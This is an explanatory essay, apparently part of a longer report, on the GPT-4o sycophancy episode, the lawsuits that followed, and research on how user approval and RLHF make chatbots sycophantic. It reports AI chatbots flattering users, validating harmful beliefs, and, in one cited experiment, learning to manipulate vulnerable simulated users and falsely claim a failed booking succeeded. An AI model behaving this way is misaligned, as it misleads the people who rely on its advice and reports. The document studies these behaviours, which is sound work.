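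The remaining warning came from the expert testers, whose unease was vague. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people disliked how it felt. It released the update because users in the test had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

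### What the New York Times reported

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check every detail. Their account mostly agrees with OpenAI's but adds a good deal about how the company made the decision.

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful for the A/B test. According to four employees, a version called HH clearly won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. In its posts, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it doesn't say that return visits helped HH win.

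The warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said that HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going, and its praise was too extravagant. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This suggests the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post indicates, since the post says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

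By that April, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the reporters that the company pays attention to it "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." People would also come back to a chatbot because they enjoyed its compliments.

This casts doubt on the remedy in OpenAI's first post, which was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether users return daily is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and HH did well on both. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people also keep opening an app that has become worse for them. To learn whether users are satisfied after a month, a company has to ask them or find out whether the advice they got was good.

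The rollback also did less than it seemed to, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, that was sycophantic too. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and programming. So the withdrawn version's sycophancy was unusual only in how strong it was, and hundreds of millions of people went on using GG.

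### Disagreement about the cause

The internal investigation described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries concluded, much as OpenAI's posts did, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This is plausible, and the company has data that nobody else does. But if the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain why GG was already too sycophantic in March. Something else must have pushed GPT-4o in that direction first. It could have been ordinary preference training, repeated A/B tests or, as Goedecke suspects, an attempt to do well on public leaderboards.

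Goedecke also thinks that people misunderstood the backlash. In his view, users objected to the flattery only because it was too clumsy to seem sincere, especially to engineers who were used to chatbots. The developers complaining on Twitter were not typical users, and he finds it plausible that the average user enjoyed the praise. If so, a company could respond by making its model flatter people more skilfully, and nobody would complain.

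The A/B test fits this reading, since ordinary users did like HH. It also resembles what happened to Sony's camera assistant, whose pictures were so bright that people rejected them at a glance. But the evidence comes from two different groups. OpenAI has not reported whether those who liked HH in the test changed their minds after a few weeks, or whether those who mocked it online would have chosen it in a blind comparison. To test Goedecke's claim, researchers would have to give people mild and strong flattery without labels, and ask for their opinions again later.

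In *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, Daniel Paleka starts from OpenAI's statement that users in the A/B test liked the model. He argues that a company can end up with a sycophantic chatbot even if it never trains on thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. If it makes changes for many reasons but releases only those that bring users back, the released changes will include real improvements. They may also include flattery, unnecessary follow-up questions, a reluctance to say "I don't know" and encouragement to treat the chatbot as a friend, all of which are easier to produce than better answers.

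Paleka doubts that this has had much effect so far, because a decision to release or reject an update carries only one bit of information, and choosing one of five candidates carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A reward based on thumbs clicks can influence the score of every answer the model writes during training. So it seems more likely that training created most of HH's flattery and the A/B test selected it. Small selections can still add up, as in the brightness example, and Paleka counted five announced updates that affected his own use of ChatGPT in October 2025 alone. He expects A/B testing to matter more in future, partly because OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing tools, in September 2025.

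### What OpenAI changed

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update properly because it expected the changes to be subtle.

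GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This independent evidence of improvement covers only crisis conversations, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 is franker about other things, such as a business plan.

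OpenAI has since added reminders to take a break. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the company also worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 to refine its models' behaviour.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to the message. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering risks losing users to one that doesn't, and record producers faced a similar problem in the loudness war.

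### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many people were upset. Some told the company that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and restored access for paying subscribers.

These users had talked to GPT-4o for months, so their preference was not a quick reaction to a compliment. This is evidence against the idea that people like flattery at first and regret it later. But someone used to a very warm chatbot will find an ordinary one cold, just as a shopper who keeps buying brighter screens will find the original one dim. The protesters also chose to speak up, so they may not represent all users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than its warmth, and some people said they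 needed the old model for creative work.

A strong attachment to a chatbot may itself be a problem. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate how many people preferred GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. OpenAI also said that it had used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April. It also remained available to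 software developers.

The new controls resemble the picture presets on a television. Someone who dislikes praise can turn the warmth down without taking it away from those who enjoy it. But a person whose delusions the chatbot is confirming is unlikely to turn it down, so the default setting matters more than it does on a television.

### Lawsuits and official action

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain them all.

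One of the people who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the April update. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their claim that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm to, among other things, his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

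Lawsuits over GPT-4o continued after its retirement. Bowen Wan died in February 2026, and in October her parents alleged in a lawsuit that the model had advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and had discouraged her from telling her doctors (Black Enterprise, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

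State governments became involved in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. Its complaint repeatedly refers to ChatGPT's "sycophancy", which ArcaMax summarises as a tendency to affirm what users believe instead of challenging it. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general also sent OpenAI a subpoena that covered sycophancy, according to Parham's *42 State Attorneys General Launch Coordinated Probe Into OpenAI*, though the source is a news aggregator.

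On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. Arizona's attorney general described sycophancy as "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails" (quoted in RadarOnline, *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States*, 2026). Texas also sued, as did California in November, over what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes as deceptive safety claims.

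OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young people that many other AI products lack (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). When the states sued, Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established the allegations.

The accounts from inside the company support part of the states' argument. They indicate that OpenAI watched return rates closely and released HH after its own staff had raised concerns about flattery. They don't show that anyone there wanted a sycophantic chatbot, and OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days. The courts may never have to settle why the model flattered people, because the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without good grounds.

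## Experiments on whether user approval produces sycophancy

Outsiders can't repeat the training that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but they can test each part of the explanation that user approval caused it. If that explanation is right, people must approve of sycophantic answers, the data used in preference training must favour those answers, and training on that data must make a model more sycophantic.

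### Whether people approve of sycophantic answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They tested 11 language models on requests for advice, on statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature, and on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They used only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. The table shows how often answers endorsed the user's behaviour, excluding those that took no clear side.

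| Material | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | 47% | no comparison |

The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, is roughly the average gap in percentage points across the first two rows. The 0% comes from how the researchers chose the posts, and some readers of the forum would have sided with the writer. Many answers took no side. The typical model clearly endorsed or rejected the user's behaviour in only 885 of its answers to the advice requests.

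The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated their position on seven-point scales.

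| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

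People approved of the answers that had this effect. They rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher and trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more. Their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. A company that compared these two chatbots by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one.

These experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, so they compare support only with disapproval. Some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told they were wrong. The researchers had considered neutral answers but found that people often read them as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiments measured whether they said they would return, not whether they did.

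In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues made some answers warm and others machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, people trusted an answer more when told that a human had written it, but this did not significantly change the answer's effect on their judgement. A sycophantic chatbot that sounds less friendly, or reminds people that it is a machine, would probably mislead them just as much.

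People may not notice sycophancy during a single conversation. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the sycophantic and critical versions as equally objective. The models rarely told people outright that they were right. When one user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

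### How much sycophancy people reward

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, made by changing its system prompt. One was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

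The researchers first tested accuracy by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
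|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, so the gap in accuracy came from giving in to pressure. People trusted the objective version less than the one with no special instructions, and they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

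A company that judged these versions by satisfaction would reject the objective one, but it would have no reason to make the ordinary version more sycophantic. Approval levels off, so this looks more like overshoot than escalation. However, each version was tested with only about 50 people, too few to detect small differences, and the ordinary version was already quite agreeable. In a separate test on questions about language research, the ordinary version took the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with about half the time for a neutral model.

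The study does not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer. Their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on two emails. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so the extra frankness had no measurable benefit on this fairly easy task.

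Some people dislike sycophancy once they recognise it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT by giving it deliberately bad business ideas. Others had asked the same question in different ways or compared its answers with another chatbot's. About 8% of the discussion concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic.

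One user wrote that ChatGPT's praise had convinced them a project would succeed. When they learned that it praised nearly everything, they lost their motivation and gave up. A reversal like this would distinguish quick approval from considered preference, though this is only one anecdote.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that, across the whole forum, 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive ones. This is a crude measure of opinion because they counted words from emotion lists, and people who post about ChatGPT are not typical users. People dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem were among those who valued the validation, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis.

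### Whether preference data rewards agreement

People's approval of sycophantic answers in an experiment affects a model only if the same preference appears in its training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in data that Anthropic had collected to make its chatbots more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors.

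The researchers also tested five chatbots that companies had trained with human feedback. When they replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

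Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models usually preferred truthful answers to well-written sycophantic ones, but sometimes chose the sycophantic ones. Stronger optimisation against the reward model used to train Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The reward model also favoured qualities other than agreement, and these could make answers less sycophantic.

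They also improved the reward model's scoring by placing each answer in a conversation where the user had explicitly asked for the truth. Choosing the best of several answers by these scores gave more truthful results than using the ordinary scores. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful answers to some extent, but gave truth too little weight by default.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that a good answer should confirm a user's claim when it is correct, so agreement isn't always a fault. They used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgements matched those of human reviewers on about 92% of test cases.

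They applied it to the Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The table compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

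Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% is close to the brighter screen's 60% in the earlier example. These figures aren't adjusted for other differences between the answers, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was longer or better.

The choices matter most when the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. For correct factual claims, the gaps were 14.2, 14.5 and 4.1 points respectively.

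Preference data therefore doesn't always reward flattery. The result depends on who makes the choices, what they are asked to judge and what the users in the conversations believe. Even choices that reward deserved agreement could lead to sycophancy, because a model may learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how much the data rewards agreement for each kind of claim, then giving some choices more or less weight before training. They did not train a model on these datasets, so they could not measure how much sycophancy each would produce.

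### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They used the same idealised formula as the colourful-pictures example, where training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(k × reward). Call this multiplier the answer's weight. The change in how often the model agrees is then:

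change in agreement = covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

The covariance and the average cover the answers that the model gave before training. A positive covariance means that agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than answers that correct the user, and in that case training increases agreement. If every answer either agrees or corrects, the covariance is:

share agreeing × share correcting × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers)

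If the model never agreed with the false belief before training, the first factor is zero, and training can't increase agreement. A model that is unsure, and so sometimes agrees with the belief and sometimes corrects it, can change the most.

Because weights grow exponentially with reward, a few very high-scoring answers can determine the outcome. In an invented example, a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every answer that corrects the belief gets a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers get 0.2, but one in ten is charming enough to get 1.5.

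| k | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

The agreeing answers have an average reward of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the correcting ones. Light training therefore makes the model slightly less sycophantic, but heavier training makes it far more sycophantic because it favours the rare agreeing answers that are charming. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or tested the model only early in training, would think that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

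### How raters' choices create the bias

When optimisation pressure is light, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues traced this to the raters' choices. Take every possible pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. The raters' bias is then:

bias = average of log(P / (1 − P))

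If the Bradley-Terry rule describes the raters' choices exactly, a positive bias means the reward model scores agreement higher on average. If the rule is only approximate, this follows only if the bias is large enough to outweigh the error.

Answers that agree with the user can win most of the votes without producing a positive bias. Suppose they get 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs and only 1% in the tenth, perhaps because the error there is obvious. They win 54% of the votes overall, but the bias is −0.09 because the strong objection in one pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine. Light training would therefore reduce agreement.

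Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If so, using independent raters would reduce sycophancy. The large gap for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where visitors also judge answers to their own questions, fits this idea. But the datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the idea directly.

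### Testing and correcting the drift

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement over correction. For each of a set of questions containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

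They then used best-of-n sampling to increase the optimisation pressure. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. This is partly a mathematical consequence of picking high-scoring answers, which will usually favour whichever kind scores higher. But the researchers had measured the scores on a different model's answers, so the result also shows that the bias carried over from one model's answers to another's.

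A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning against a reward model than before it. Reinforcement learning is closer than best-of-n sampling to what companies do, but this result comes from a single comparison.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

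penalty = (1/k) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example above, the penalty at k = 5 is 0.54, which lowers agreement from 79% to the original 20%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model's behaviour least, as measured by KL divergence.

The correction requires reliably recognising both false beliefs and agreement with them, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion. The model could also learn in training to exploit the agreement detector's mistakes. Even a perfect correction would leave the model as sycophantic as it was before preference training. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

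### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played users with requests such as advice on personal problems or help making a booking. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Some encouraged a user's harmful habits, and some claimed that a failed booking had gone through.

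When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots still learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that read 100 random conversations would find only about two with vulnerable users, and average scores would look fine.

The team tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. Each safeguard helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

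The experiment shows that training a model on user approval can lead it to manipulate people, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers decided how gullible the simulated users were and how those users would rate the chatbot. Real users may be harder to manipulate, and companies usually combine user ratings with other rewards.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much smaller effect when a language model rated the answers. They chose 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Another language model was asked to write a rubric for each value, without any mention of sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that avoided correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong".

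For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with the rubric and another with a rubric that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations and the second in 36.9%. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and the first group agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values. With randomly chosen values, the rubric sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A company could therefore add some sycophancy by accident while trying to make its chatbot supportive, even if no user ever rated an answer.

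### Sycophancy that approval did not create

Most of the inappropriate agreement in this experiment occurred regardless of the rubrics. A copy of the Llama model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, and rubrics that discouraged supportiveness and similar values lowered the rate by only about one percentage point. The model's developer had already trained it before the experiment, so earlier preference training may explain some of this agreement.

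Shapira and colleagues' starting model had learned from example answers but had not yet undergone preference training. It must already have agreed with some false beliefs, because best-of-n sampling reduced its sycophancy on questions where the reward model scored corrections higher. People often agree with each other in the text that models learn from, and example answers tend to be polite. Optimising for approval may therefore strengthen a habit the model already has.

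Information about the user can also increase sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of a different person had little effect. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory made GPT-4o more sycophantic in some cases, although chatbots with a memory feature may hold less information about a user or present it less prominently.

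Without a profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding the profile raised the rate by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Developers use some form of preference training for nearly all commercial chatbots, so these differences suggest that such training need not produce much sycophancy, at least of the kind this test detects.

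### Ratings given after the consequences

If people approve of bad advice because they haven't yet seen its consequences, a company could ask for their feedback later. This worked in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where only the chatbot trained on feedback given after a simulated purchase kept its good rating.

Waiting may work less well for personal advice. A shopper who ordered an 8K screen can check the resolution, but someone who has fallen out with a friend may never find out whether an apology would have helped. Sycophantic advice could even raise its own later ratings. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more certain that they were right, so someone who took such advice and lost the friendship might blame the friend and remember the chatbot as helpful.

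In *Position*, a 2026 paper about chatbots and well-being, Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained for long-term benefit instead of immediate approval. Its success would be measured by later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. It would have to explain its objections, and the user could always overrule it.

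The paper acknowledges that later outcomes are hard to use in training because they are rare and noisy. A good or bad month may have little to do with one conversation, whereas a thumbs-up arrives at once and refers to a particular answer. Optional modes also depend on people choosing them, and those who most enjoy having their views confirmed may be the least likely to choose a coaching mode.

An easier remedy is to change the instructions. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical, according to Stanford. But Naveed and Fain's objective version also relied on instructions, and people were less satisfied with it. If a company adopted such instructions and then A/B tested them using user ratings, it might well remove them.

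Researchers could test delayed feedback on personal advice by randomly giving people with a real conflict either sycophantic or frank advice, then following them for several months. They would also need to ask the other person in the conflict how things turned out, since the chatbot's flattery of the user would not affect that person's answer.
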